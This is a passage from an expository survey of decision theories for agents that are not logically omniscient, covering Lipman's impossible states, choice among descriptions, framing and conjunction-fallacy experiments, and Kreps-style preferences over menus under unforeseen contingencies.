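The $50 in the example depends on the agent reading the bet as losing in {*q*}. That reading is natural, but Lipman does not restrict how *h* extends acts to impossible states. Without restrictions, the same choices are compatible with different beliefs, and Lipman acknowledges that natural restrictions would be worth studying.

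Suppose the probabilities of {*p*, *q*}, {*r*} and {*q*} are 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9. The agent now treats each act as paying, in {*q*}, a quarter of what it pays if the number is even plus three quarters of what it pays if the number is odd. A $100 bet on *p* then pays $25 in the impossible state. After learning *q*, the agent gives that state a probability of 2/3, compared with 1/2 before, and values the bet at 1/3 × $100 + 2/3 × $25 = $50. The other figures in the table are also unchanged, as is the agent's ranking of the acts after every piece of information. An observer who knew all these rankings therefore could not tell which probabilities the agent held.

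The states are not unique either. In place of {*q*}, the theorist can add {*q*, *r*}, in which the number is odd and its square is even. This seems closer to what someone who could not do the proof would imagine. If each act pays in {*q*, *r*} what it pays in {*r*}, and the three states are equally probable, every ranking is again the same. But with {*q*} in the model, an agent that learns the number is odd is certain that its square is odd, whereas with {*q*, *r*} it thinks the square is as likely to be even as odd. In an appendix, Lipman characterizes the state sets that fit a given agent. The theorist must choose among these sets, but preferences over ordinary acts cannot narrow the choice further.

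Lipman's proof of Theorem 3 relies little on the probabilities. He gives the same probability to every state he needs, then works out what each act has to pay in the impossible states to reproduce the agent's rankings. This method can reproduce even foolish rankings. Suppose that after learning *q* the agent prefers a sure $10 to a sure $20, although it prefers more money in every other case. The theorist can say that in {*q*} the agent expects to lose twice the amount the act is supposed to pay. The sure $10 then has an average value of −$5 and the sure $20 an average value of −$10, so the preference is consistent with Theorem 3, including weak state independence.

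Lipman requires the agent to give positive probability to the possible states that fit its information, unless that information leaves it indifferent between all acts. He points out that otherwise the theorist could put all the probability on impossible states, and the result would be almost trivial. But the $10 example shows that the requirement does not guarantee sensible choices, because the payments in the impossible states can outweigh those in the possible ones.

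Lipman answers the charge that models of bounded rationality are ad hoc by arguing that his impossible states have the same justification as utilities and subjective probabilities. All of them are a simple way to represent preferences that meet certain conditions. This answers someone who objects to impossible states as such. But unlike Savage's axioms, which fix an agent's probabilities, Lipman's conditions fix neither the probabilities nor the states, so his representation is a weaker guide to what the agent believes.

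The same defence deals with the regress that arises because deciding how much to think also takes thought. Lipman replies that the problem of how best to use limited abilities exists only in the theorist's description of what the agent does, so it makes no sense to ask how the agent solves it. This is a fair reply for a theory that describes choices, but such a theory can't help an agent decide whether to work out the digit, because it takes the agent's ranking of the options as given.

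Cozic makes a related criticism of impossible states in general. He says they provide a framework for expressing what an agent fails to see, but no substantial theory of what real people fail to see. They also keep one idealization, since an agent with a faulty set of states can still always find the best act given those states. He calls Lipman's model very specific and asks what a closer counterpart to Savage's theorem would look like, one that derived the impossible states from a single ranking of acts.

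### Agents that run out of time

The consistency condition also excludes some ordinary failures of reasoning. Lipman gives the example of an agent with a fixed amount of time for computation. The agent can deduce *I*′ from *I*, and *I*″ from *I*′, but it seems reasonable that it would not have time to get from *I* to *I*″. Then *I* is more informative than *I*′, and *I*′ is more informative than *I*″, but *I* is not more informative than *I*″. No set of states can reproduce this pattern, because if every state that contains *I* also contains *I*′, and every state that contains *I*′ also contains *I*″, then every state that contains *I* contains *I*″.

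For example, suppose the agent has the rule for the box in front of it and time to work out five digits of √2. If it learns the first 9,990 digits (*I*), it can reach the 9,995th. If it learns the first 9,995 (*I*′), it can reach the 10,000th (*I*″) and will know what is in the box.

Under Lipman's formal definition, *I* is more informative than *I*′ only if learning both leaves the agent's ranking the same as learning *I* alone. An agent that learns both has the first 9,995 digits, so it can go on to calculate the 10,000th and may change its mind about the box. *I* is then not more informative than *I*′, and the chain in his example does not break the condition. But a state in which *I* is true and *I*″ is false must also make *I*′ false, because this agent always gets from *I*′ to *I*″. The model therefore misdescribes the agent as doubting the 9,995th digit, which it has already calculated.

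The condition fails outright if the agent runs out of time on *I* before it gets to *I*′. It might begin from the first list of digits it receives and never look at the longer one. Learning *I*′ in addition to *I* then makes no difference to the agent, although *I*′ alone would have led it to the answer. In that case, no extended set of states fits its rankings. Blume and colleagues cite Lipman's paper as a use of impossible states to model resource-bounded reasoning, but his theory suits an agent that lacks particular inferences better than one that lacks time, which was largely Savage's difficulty about π.

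The second half of the consistency condition rules out a different kind of agent, which Lipman also finds quite plausible. Suppose a reader is halfway through a detective story. Reminding her of either of two clues alone doesn't change whom she suspects, but reminding her of both leads her to name the real culprit. What she has read is then at least as informative as each clue separately but less informative than the two together. States cannot represent this, because any state in which each clue is true is one in which both are.

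Lipman suggests a way to bring the effort of thinking back into the theory. The theorist would derive the agent's states for one fixed set of options, then for others, and see how the states change. An agent should calculate more when more depends on the answer, so its states should draw finer distinctions as the stakes rise. If it treats the rule as equivalent to "the box holds $200" when the box is worth a fortune, but not when it is worth $200, the theorist can infer something about how much effort the calculation takes. Lipman proposes this as future work and does not say how to put a number on that effort.

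### A restriction that narrows the states

The theory has more content when the theorist adds assumptions about how the agent reasons. One of Lipman's examples is an agent that *respects simple implication*, meaning that whenever one sentence implies another, the agent recognizes that the first is at least as informative as the second. The agent may still fail to combine several premises.

By Theorem 4, if the language contains no contradictions, the agent respects simple implication exactly when every state in the extended set can be built from possible states in two steps. The first step takes one or more groups of possible states and keeps, for each group, only the sentences that all its states share. The second step pools the sentences kept from every group.

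Suppose the sentences are "divisible by 2", "divisible by 3", "divisible by 6", and their denials, all about the same number. An agent may learn that the number is divisible by 2 and by 3 and not realize that it is divisible by 6. The impossible state that represents this contains only "divisible by 2" and "divisible by 3". It results from pooling what two pairs of possible states have in common. The state of a number divisible by all three and the state of a number divisible only by 2 share just the sentence "divisible by 2". The state of a number divisible by all three and the state of a number divisible only by 3 share just "divisible by 3". Pooling cannot produce a state that contains "divisible by 6" without "divisible by 2", because the first sentence alone implies the second. Six sentences allow 64 collections, and only 25 of them, including the four possible states, satisfy Theorem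 4.

The restriction determines what may be true in an impossible state, but not the state's probability or the payoffs of acts there. It also connects Lipman's theory with earlier work in logic. In 1979, the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom studied two kinds of impossible state, one made of what possible states have in common and the other made by pooling possible states. Lipman's construction generalizes both and so gives their logic a basis in an agent's preferences.

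Lipman calls simple implication intuitive, though not trivial. It is a mild requirement when the sentences are few and simple, but it becomes severe as the language grows. Finitely many axioms can be written as one long sentence that implies every theorem, so an agent that respects simple implication must recognize every theorem. The agent with the box violates it, because the rule on the blackboard, taken as one sentence, implies that the box holds $200. The agent that learns *q* and cannot prove *p* also violates it. Lipman's other worked case goes further and assumes that the agent recognizes every equivalence, which bears on ambiguity.

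### Contracts and the wording of bets

Lipman suggests that the theory could help explain why people prefer simple contracts. Suppose a worker dislikes risk and an employer is indifferent to it. Standard theory predicts that the employer will insure the worker fully, leaving her equally well off in every possible state. The worker may not see that complicated terms achieve this. In some of the impossible states that represent her view, the contract may leave her worse off, so she may prefer a simpler contract that offers less insurance. The two sides may also disagree about what the contract means. For the same reason, traders may not realize that a set of markets lets them insure against everything.

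To model this properly, Lipman would treat a contract as a function from statements to payments, and he suggests doing the same for acts. The example of the even square shows why he might want to. After learning *q*, the agent should be willing to pay $99 for a ticket that pays $100 if *q* is true, but may still hesitate to pay that much for the same kind of ticket on *p*. In the theorem as it stands, the two tickets are the same act, so *h* assigns them the same payment in the impossible state. If that payment is zero, the agent values the ticket on *q* at $50 even after learning that *q* is true. If it is $100, the agent values the ticket on *p* at $100, so its failure to do the proof no longer affects the bet.

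## Theories in which people choose among descriptions

Under Lipman's theorem, tickets on two equivalent sentences are the same act, even for an agent that does not see the equivalence. Blume and colleagues avoid this by making descriptions the objects of choice. "$100 if the number is even" and "$100 if its square is even" are different descriptions, so an agent can rank them differently.

### Options as programs

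Real options do not come with a list of states. People choose between things like buying 100 shares of IBM and leaving the money in the bank. Blume and colleagues therefore begin with a finite list of *primitive choices* of this kind and a finite list of *primitive tests*, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. Tests can be combined using "and" and "not". An option is either a primitive choice or a short program:

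**if** *t* **then** *a* **else** *b*

Here *t* is a test, and *a* and *b* are options, which may themselves be programs. The box, for example, is "if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, then nothing, else $200".

The agent also has a *theory*, a set of tests that it takes to be true of the world. If its theory includes "the digit is not 1", the agent treats the box as equivalent to $200. If not, the agent can give the digit one chance in ten of being 1 and value the box at $180, which Savage's framework does not allow.

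In the simplest case, a state is a complete set of answers to the primitive tests that is consistent with the agent's theory. The tests "the number is even" and "its square is even" have four possible sets of answers. An agent that knows that even numbers have even squares rules out the one in which the number is even and its square is not. Suppose it thinks the other three are equally likely and then learns that the square is even. A ticket that pays $100 if the square is even is now worth $100 to the agent, and a ticket that pays $100 if the number is even is worth $50, as they should be to someone who cannot prove that a number with an even square must be even.

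### The cancellation axiom

Savage's axioms concern acts defined on states, so they cannot be applied directly to programs. Blume and colleagues replace them with an axiom called *cancellation*. It applies to two lists of programs that, whatever the answers to the tests, lead to the same primitive choices, each the same number of times. If the agent finds every program in one list at least as good as its counterpart in the other, it must not find any of them strictly better.

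For example, suppose an investor has these preferences:

| Preferred program | Rejected program |
|---|---|
| If the broker recommends shares, buy IBM, else buy bonds | If the broker recommends shares, buy Google, else buy bonds |
| If the broker recommends shares, buy Google, else hold cash | If the broker recommends shares, buy IBM, else hold cash |

Each column contains one purchase of IBM and one of Google if the broker recommends shares, and one purchase of bonds and one holding of cash otherwise. The preferences therefore violate cancellation. They also violate the sure-thing principle, because the investor's choice between IBM and Google depends on what he would do if the broker did not recommend shares.

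Cancellation also rules out circular preferences and requires the agent to be indifferent between programs that its own theory makes equivalent. The agent can therefore prefer one of two equivalent descriptions only if it fails to notice that they are equivalent. The decision theory covers the patient who cannot subtract, but not the patient who knows that the survival and death rates are equivalent and still reacts differently to them.

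The main theorem applies to an agent that can compare any two of the programs on offer. Its preferences satisfy cancellation exactly when it ranks the programs by expected utility for some set of states, set of outcomes, probability function, utility function and reading of each program as a function from states to outcomes. The modeller supplies only the tests, the primitive choices and the agent's theory. If the agent cannot compare some programs, perhaps because it has not had time to think, a stronger form of cancellation yields a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function. The agent then considers one program at least as good as another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every pair.

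The numbers are far from unique. Suppose there are two primitive choices, *a* and *b*, and one test, *t*. An agent ranks *a* first, then "if *t* then *a* else *b*", then "if *t* then *b* else *a*", and *b* last. Any probability of *t* above one half fits this ranking, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that is 51% sure of *t* from one that is 99% sure. Savage avoids this by having the agent rank an enormous number of acts. Blume and colleagues require less information about the agent's preferences, so they can infer less about its beliefs.

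### Surgery or radiation

Their main example of framing is an experiment that McNeil and colleagues published in 1982, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that, of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the period after the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read how many people die by the same points, which is 10 and 66 for surgery and 0 and 78 for radiation. Both versions also gave figures for the first year. Only 18% of those who read about survival preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths.

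In the theory, the survival figures are one test and the mortality figures are another. A patient whose own theory does not link them may think one set could be correct without the other. The table gives illustrative utilities for such a patient, who thinks the three states equally likely. A fourth state, in which neither set of figures is correct, does not affect the choice.

| State | Surgery | Radiation |
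|---|---|---|
| Both sets of figures are correct | 60 | 50 |
| Only the survival figures are correct | 80 | 50 |
| Only the mortality figures are correct | 20 | 50 |

After reading the survival figures, the patient values surgery at (60 + 80) ÷ 2 = 70 and chooses it over radiation. After reading the mortality figures, he values surgery at (60 + 20) ÷ 2 = 40 and chooses radiation. If someone explains that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths, he adds this to his theory, and the last two states disappear. Under either wording, he then values surgery at 60 and radiation at 50, so he chooses surgery.

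Blume and colleagues suggest measuring framing bias by the probability that exactly one of two equivalent tests is true. The measure is only as reliable as the probabilities, which the patient's choices do not determine. A modeller could explain the same choices by making the last two states less likely and the utilities in them more extreme.

So far, the agent may not know arithmetic but must know the logic of "and" and "not". Few people would see at a glance that "*t*₁ and *t*₂, or else *t*₃" is equivalent to "it is not the case that *t*₁ and *t*₃ are both false or that *t*₂ and *t*₃ are both false". To allow for this, the theorists let a state make any combination of sentences true or false, including a sentence and its negation together. Such states are impossible states like Lipman's, and the theorems still hold if the programs contain only finitely many tests.

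### Reading implications from bets

A modeller who uses this theory still has to say which equivalences the agent recognizes. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, infer them from bets. One of their bets pays a fixed amount if at least one sentence on a list is true, and nothing otherwise. Suppose an agent knows that even numbers have even squares. It will pay no more for a bet that a number or its square is even than for a bet that the square is even, because it knows that the first bet wins only if the second does. If it cannot prove that a number with an even square must be even, it will pay more for the combined bet than for a bet that the number is even.

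The general definition, which they call *subjective implication*, uses lists of sentences Φ, Ψ and Γ:

Φ implies Ψ, for the agent, when it is indifferent between a bet on Ψ ∪ Γ and a bet on Φ ∪ Ψ ∪ Γ, for every payment and every Γ

The extra list Γ guards against coincidence. If adding Φ raised the value of some bet that already included Ψ, the agent could not believe that Ψ is true whenever Φ is.

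Each state in the model is a collection of lists that the agent thinks could be true together, and it contains everything the agent believes those lists imply. The agent thinks one sentence implies another exactly when the second is true in every state where the first is true. Such a set of states exists whenever the agent's ranking of bets is transitive and the agent finds each bet at least as good as itself.

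Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that, apart from relabelling and duplicate states, there is a unique largest set of states that fits the agent's perceived implications and, if the agent distinguishes only finitely many lists, a unique smallest one. Any set between the two fits equally well. Suppose an agent treats "the die has been rolled" as equivalent to the list "the result is odd, the result is even". The smallest set has two states, odd and even. The largest also includes a state in which the die has been rolled but neither sentence on the list is true by itself. The agent's bets cannot show whether it has this extra state in mind.

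In Lipman's theory, an observer could not tell whether the agent's impossible state was one in which the number is odd and its square even, or one that leaves open whether the number is odd or even. Here the observer can find out by offering a $100 ticket that wins if the number is even or if it is odd, and then adding "or if its square is even". An agent that imagines an odd number with an even square already expects to win in every state, so it will pay nothing extra for the addition. An agent whose impossible state leaves the matter open will pay more for the new ticket, for example $100 instead of $66.67 if the three states are equally likely.

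### Linda the bank teller

The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging "A and B" more likely than A alone. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to subjects a woman named Linda, a philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. 85% of subjects ranked her as most likely to be a feminist, then a feminist bank teller, then a bank teller.

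One explanation is that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". A subject who gives this a probability of 5%, "feminist bank teller" 15%, and "feminist but not a bank teller" 50% would produce the ranking found in the experiment. Another explanation is that people take "and" to mean "either". Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show how to distinguish the two by changing a ticket that wins on "bank teller and feminist" so that it also wins on "bank teller". A subject who reads in an unspoken "not a feminist" will pay more for the new ticket, but one who takes "and" to mean "either" will not. They present both explanations as consistent with the experiment, but the "either" reading makes "bank teller and feminist" at least as likely as "feminist", and most subjects ranked "feminist" higher.

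Suppose the first subject now realizes that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A $100 ticket on "bank teller" rises in value from $5 to $20 because that sentence is now true in more states. The states themselves stay the same, whereas deduction in Cozic's account eliminates some of them. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that changes of this kind are exactly those in which the agent keeps every implication it already recognized. The agent can still get worse in other ways, for example by ceasing to understand "and", which cannot happen if it only eliminates states.

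### Terms with more than one reading

The same misunderstanding can hide the fact that one option is always better than another. Suppose contract *f* pays $4 if Linda is a bank teller and $2 if she is not. Contract *g* pays $3 if she is a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, and $1 if she is not a bank teller. Anyone who understands the terms will prefer *f*, which pays $1 more in every case. The table shows how the contracts look to the subject who takes "bank teller" to exclude feminists.

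| Linda is | Contract *f* | Contract *g* |
|---|---|---|
| A bank teller and not a feminist | $4 | $3 |
| A feminist bank teller | $2 | $3 or $1 |
| Neither of these | $2 | $1 |

If Linda is a feminist bank teller, this subject thinks that two clauses of *g* apply and cannot tell which payment she would get. If she gives the three rows probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, *f* is worth $2.20 and *g* is worth between $1.20 and $2.40. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin assume that a cautious agent prefers one option to another only if the first option's lowest value exceeds the second's highest, so this subject does not prefer *f* to *g*.

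She would not make this mistake if *f* paid $4 and $3.50. However she reads the contracts, she can only expect payments that appear in them, and the lowest payment in *f* would be higher than the highest in *g*. Economists call this relation *obvious dominance*. Recognizing it requires much less reasoning than comparing the contracts state by state, which depends on matching up their terms correctly.

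The distinction matters in a *second-price auction*, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is never worse than bidding less. Suppose a bidder values an object at $4, her only rival bids $1, and she does not see that her own bid has no effect on what she pays if she wins. She may think a bid of $4 could cost her anything from $1 to $4, and a bid of $3 anything from $1 to $3. She then has no clear reason to bid $4. The cautious rule does not determine what she bids instead, because it does not rank options whose ranges overlap.

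### Hypothetical expected utility

Piermont (2021), in *Hypothetical Expected Utility*, starts from states that the modeller already knows and lets the agent misread events. Let *r*(*H*) be the event that the agent has in mind when told about the event *H*. If μ is a probability measure on the states, the agent values a $1 bet on *H* at μ(*r*(*H*)) instead of μ(*H*). The reading has to meet three conditions:

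- *r*(*H*) includes every state in *H*, so the agent never rules out the truth.
- Reading *r*(*H*) again does not change it.
- The reading of "*H* or *G*" is the reading of *H* combined with the reading of *G*.

One application is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the prize is and opens another door that does not have the prize behind it. If the prize is behind door 1, he is equally likely to open door 2 or door 3.

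| Prize behind | Host opens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/6 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

If the host opens door 2, the prize is behind door 3 with probability 1/3 ÷ (1/6 + 1/3) = 2/3, so the contestant should switch. Many people think switching makes no difference. They seem to read "the host opens door 2" as "the prize is not behind door 2", which wrongly includes the second row. Under that reading, doors 1 and 3 each have probability 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2.

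In Piermont's example, the contestant misreads only the two events in which the host opens a particular door. This violates the third condition because she reads each row correctly by itself. If she instead never distinguishes the first two rows, the example works and the answer is still 1/2.

This contestant would pay up to $66.67 for a $100 ticket on the host opening door 2, and the same for a ticket on door 3, though the host must open exactly one of these doors. Her valuations come from a *capacity*, a measure of likelihood that need not be additive. To value an option with several possible payments, she starts at zero, multiplies each increase in payment by the capacity of getting at least that much, and adds the results. The two tickets together pay $100 whichever door the host opens, so she values the pair at $100, not $133.33.

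The agent's choices determine *r* uniquely, and they determine μ on all the events that can be built from its readings. But this result depends on defining acts on the true states, so two descriptions of the same act are still the same option. The theory also requires the agent to recognize every true implication between events, so the agent can err only by seeing implications that do not hold, such as "if the prize is not behind door 2, the host opens door 2". Piermont accepts that the theory therefore cannot explain the conjunction fallacy.

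### Vague descriptions and different languages

Some descriptions are hard to compare even for someone who makes no logical mistakes. "An apple" could be crisp or bruised, and a contract clause could cover many situations. Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, study an agent that judges each description by the worst thing that fits it. If apples are worth between 3 and 9 to the agent and bananas between 2 and 10, it prefers "an apple". Two axioms characterize this behaviour. A more specific description is never worse than a less specific one, and if two descriptions are each better than a third, then "one or the other" is also better than the third. Piermont and Pivato derive a set of outcomes and a ranking of them from the agent's ranking of descriptions, although the language may be unable to single out any one outcome. A worker who distrusts a complicated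 contract may be reasoning this way, without making the logical errors Lipman had in mind.

Two people may also describe the world in different terms. In Blume and colleagues' example, a trader who studies price-earnings ratios can sell Google shares to one who studies astrology, although neither understands the other's tests. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, ask how such people can translate each other's statements. In their example, one person describes oil prices in steps of $10 and another in steps of 100 yuan, or $15. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between $75 and $105, which the first person cannot express. The widest range she can express within it is $80 to $100, and the narrowest that contains it is $70 to $110. If she gives these ranges probabilities of 40% and 60%, say, she can conclude only that the probability of the original statement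 lies between the two.

Guerdjikova and colleagues show that translations of this kind exist exactly when both languages can be interpreted as partial descriptions of a single set of states. Each speaker knows every logical consequence of what she believes in her own language, so the model relaxes the assumption that people share a language but keeps logical omniscience.

### Can a rich enough language explain any choice?

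A modeller who can decide which sentences an agent treats as different can present almost any choice as sensible. A patient who chooses surgery after reading survival rates and radiation after reading death rates can be modelled as maximizing expected utility, but so can a patient who does the opposite. This objection applies to all these theories, but it is stronger against some than others.

In Blume and colleagues' theory, choices that involve the same tests still constrain one another. No theory of the world can reconcile the investor's preferences about IBM and Google with expected utility. But their main theorem lets the modeller choose the outcomes, so surgery in one state can count as a different outcome from surgery in another. They concede that the expected utility formula is then meaningful only if something outside the theory justifies that choice. A version of the theorem for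 outcomes such as money is stricter, because the agent must rank sums of money the same way whatever it learns. This version excludes an agent, allowed by Lipman's theorem, that prefers $10 to $20 only after learning that a square is even.

The objection applies more strongly to Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's general result, which requires little more than a transitive ranking and so covers even an agent that would pay less for a ticket with more ways to win. They get testable predictions by adding conditions, for example that the agent recognizes logical equivalences or understands "and", "or" and "not". An observer can test each condition with bets. The subject who will pay extra to add "feminist bank teller" to a ticket on "bank teller" fails the condition about implication.

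The other theories are easier to refute. An agent who commits the conjunction fallacy refutes hypothetical expected utility. Many shoppers would probably prefer "an apple" to "a bruised apple", which violates Piermont and Pivato's axiom about specific descriptions.

All these tests depend on the modeller fixing the language before he sees the choices. Otherwise, he could explain away the investor's preferences by claiming that "the broker recommends shares" meant one thing in the programs with bonds and another in the programs with cash.

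## Unforeseen contingencies and the wish to keep options open

The programs, tickets and contracts in these theories mention only possibilities that somebody has already described. An *unforeseen contingency* is a possibility that the agent cannot describe in advance, so no test or ticket can refer to it. The agent may still suspect that such possibilities exist. Someone booking a dinner several months ahead may refuse to order today because she cannot say what could change her mind about the food. Kreps proposed that an agent who knows its understanding is incomplete shows this by preferring larger *menus*, which are sets of options from which it will choose later.

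### How Kreps values a menu

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers an agent that ranks menus now and picks one option from its menu later. The ranking must meet three conditions:

- The agent can compare any two menus, and its preferences are never circular.
- A menu is at least as good as any shorter menu made by removing options from it.
- If adding certain options to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a longer version of that menu makes it no better either.

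Lipman's ordering of information follows the same pattern as the third condition. An agent that knows exactly what it will want also meets a stricter condition, which Kreps drops. Such an agent values a menu only for its best option, so two menus combined are never better than the better of the two.

For a finite set of options, he proves that a ranking meets the three conditions exactly when there are a set *S* of subjective states and a utility function *U* such that the agent ranks each menu *x* by

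V(*x*) = Σ max U(*b*, *s*)

The sum is over the states *s* in *S*, and the maximum is over the options *b* on the menu. It is as if the agent expects to learn the state and then choose the best option in it, and adds up the results in advance. The table gives an example with two states.

| Menu | State 1 | State 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Steak | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Fish and steak | 4 | 3 | 7 |

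The diner prefers the longer menu to either dish alone, although she will eat only one dish. If fish were better in both states, adding steak would be worth nothing to her. Her preference for the longer menu therefore implies at least two states. Kreps derives these states from her ranking of menus, so the modeller doesn't have to list what might happen.

### From uncertain tastes to unforeseen contingencies

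In 1979 Kreps presented the theorem as a theory of flexibility, and economists usually read the states as tastes the agent may turn out to have. Kreps gave it another reading in 1992, which Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini explain in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (1998). In their example, an agent can buy an umbrella, save his money or invest it in Haiti. He considers only whether it will rain. The investment will gain 10 if there is no revolution in Haiti and lose 100 if there is one, a possibility he has not thought of. Savage's framework requires investing to have a single consequence when it rains, but the consequence also depends on whether there is a revolution.

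Kreps lets the agent sign a contract *f* that assigns a menu to each state *s* that the agent foresees. Its value is

V(*f*) = Σ Σ max U(*b*, θ, *s*)

The sums run over the foreseen states *s* and over subjective states θ, which divide each foreseen state more finely. If the agent believed that "rain" and "no rain" covered everything relevant, he would lose nothing by fixing his choice for each today. If he would rather decide about the investment later, even for a given state of the weather, he must think something besides the weather could matter. He need not be able to say what it is, since θ describes only how much he would like each option.

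Giving an event zero probability is different from failing to foresee it. An agent who has considered a revolution and ruled it out learns nothing from being told that there might or might not be one. Dekel and colleagues point out that the same remark can change the decision of an agent who never thought of a revolution.

Economists did not simply write down what an agent who faces unforeseen contingencies knows, because logical omniscience rules out such contingencies in the usual models of knowledge. The argument assumes that unawareness has three properties. First, an agent unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it. Second, an agent unaware of an event does not know that the event has occurred, and does not know that it does not know. Third, an agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event. Now suppose an agent is unaware of a revolution. By the first property,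 it is unaware of its own unawareness. By the second, it does not know that it does not know about this unawareness. But by the third, "the agent does not know that it is unaware of a revolution" is true in every state. The agent therefore fails to know something that is true in every state, which a logically omniscient agent cannot do.

### Menus of lotteries

Kreps's theorem does not determine a unique set of states. Suppose a diner cares only about the number of dishes on the menu and always prefers more. At least two different sets of states fit her ranking of menus.

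| Dish | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the A states, and 3, 5 and 6 with the B states. The two sets share no ranking of the dishes, since every A state has a tie and no B state does, so it is hard to treat either set as the diner's view of the future.

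*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) solves this problem by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and pasta, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between fish and steak. With the A states, the menu is worth 5 before and after the addition, but with the B states its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because in B2 the diner likes steak best and pasta least, and would choose the new lottery. An observer can therefore tell the two sets of states apart by asking whether the diner would pay for the addition.

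The main axiom is *independence*, adapted to menus. If the agent prefers menu *x* to menu *y*, then for every menu *z* and every λ above 0 and up to 1, it must prefer

λ*x* + (1 − λ)*z* to λ*y* + (1 − λ)*z*

The mixture of *x* and *z* contains every lottery that gives an option from *x* with probability λ and an option from *z* otherwise. Dekel and colleagues defend the axiom by first imagining that a coin toss decides which menu the diner gets. If tails gives her *z* in either case and heads gives her *x* or *y*, only her preference between *x* and *y* should matter. With a mixed menu, she has to choose a lottery before the coin falls. If she is certain her later preferences will obey the ordinary independence axiom for lotteries, she will pick the same dish for heads as she would have picked after the toss. This is a strong assumption about someone who cannot foresee her circumstances,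 since she must be sure her preferences will obey the ordinary axiom in all of them.

Together with technical conditions, the axiom gives Kreps's sum over states, with an expected utility function in each state. The set of rankings that these functions represent, called the *subjective state space*, is essentially unique. If a menu's value need not be a sum over states, a weaker condition is enough to make the states unique, namely that the agent doesn't care whether it may also randomize among the items on its menu. An agent that is more uncertain about the future, in a sense that Dekel and colleagues define by its preferences, has a larger subjective state space. But the agent's probabilities can't be identified from its choices, because halving the probability of a state and doubling all the utilities in it would leave every choice the same.

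Dekel and colleagues also allow an agent to prefer a shorter menu, for example to avoid being tempted by an unhealthy snack. Some states then count against a menu, and the theory identifies which ones.

Two of the theorems needed repair. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, a correction under the original title, credit the economist Jacob Sagi with a counterexample to one of them. It has three options and two states:

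| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 |
| *c* | 2 | 2 |

If the agent multiplies the best utilities in the two states instead of adding them, it is indifferent between {*a*} and {*a*, *b*}, both worth 0, although *b* is better than *a* in state 2. Replacing each option with an even chance of that option or *c* makes the menus worth 1 and 1.5, so the agent is no longer indifferent. The original theorem, which covered agents that always value a gain in any state, required mixing to preserve only strict preferences, but mixing must preserve indifference as well.

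The other error was in the theorem for the additive formula. The theorem needs a stronger continuity condition, which limits how fast a menu's value can change as its contents change. This condition is unnecessary if there are finitely many states or if a larger menu is never worse, so the correction doesn't affect Kreps's case.

### Three reasons to keep both options

Even if the set of states is unique, that does not explain why the agent has those states. Suppose the agent choosing between $190 and the box will finish calculating the digit tomorrow. The table weights each payment by its probability. The digit has a one in ten chance of being 1, in which case the box is empty.

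| Menu | Digit is not 1 | Digit is 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | $180 | $0 | $180 |
| $190 | $171 | $19 | $190 |
| Box and $190 | $180 | $19 | $199 |

The agent will pay up to $9 to postpone its choice, even though it foresees every relevant possibility and knows that it wants money. One of its two subjective states is impossible. Kreps's theorem permits this because a subjective state is only a ranking of options and need not describe a consistent world.

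Now suppose someone can have $190 or a concert ticket. She thinks there is a 90% chance that she will be in the mood for the concert, which would make the ticket worth $200 to her. Otherwise it would be worth nothing. She values the ticket alone, the money alone and the choice between them at the same three figures as in the previous example. The same is true of a buyer who can have $190 or a second-hand machine worth $200 if it has no serious problem. The buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a problem she cannot name will make the machine worthless, and expects to know by tomorrow. Uncertain tastes, an unforeseen contingency and an unfinished calculation therefore produce the same ranking of menus. Menus of lotteries do not distinguish the three cases either, because in each of the two states the person ranks the lotteries the same way in all three cases.

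Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether their agent foresees its subjective states or only behaves as if it did, and they prefer the term "subjective contingencies". Nehring (1999), who derives a related result for acts that yield menus, describes uncertainty about future preferences as "reflecting anticipated unforeseen contingencies". On that view, the concertgoer may be uncertain of her mood because she cannot foresee what sort of day she will have. This view connects two of the explanations but does not cover the agent with the box.

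### What could separate them

Here too, an observer can learn more by intervening. If he tells the agent with the box the digit, it will stop paying to postpone its choice, while the concertgoer and the buyer of the machine will not care. If he mentions that the machine's motor might or might not be obsolete, the buyer may change her mind because she had not thought of it, whereas the agent with the box learns nothing from hearing that the digit might or might not be 1. The observer has to guess what someone has overlooked in order to test for it, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that nothing was overlooked.

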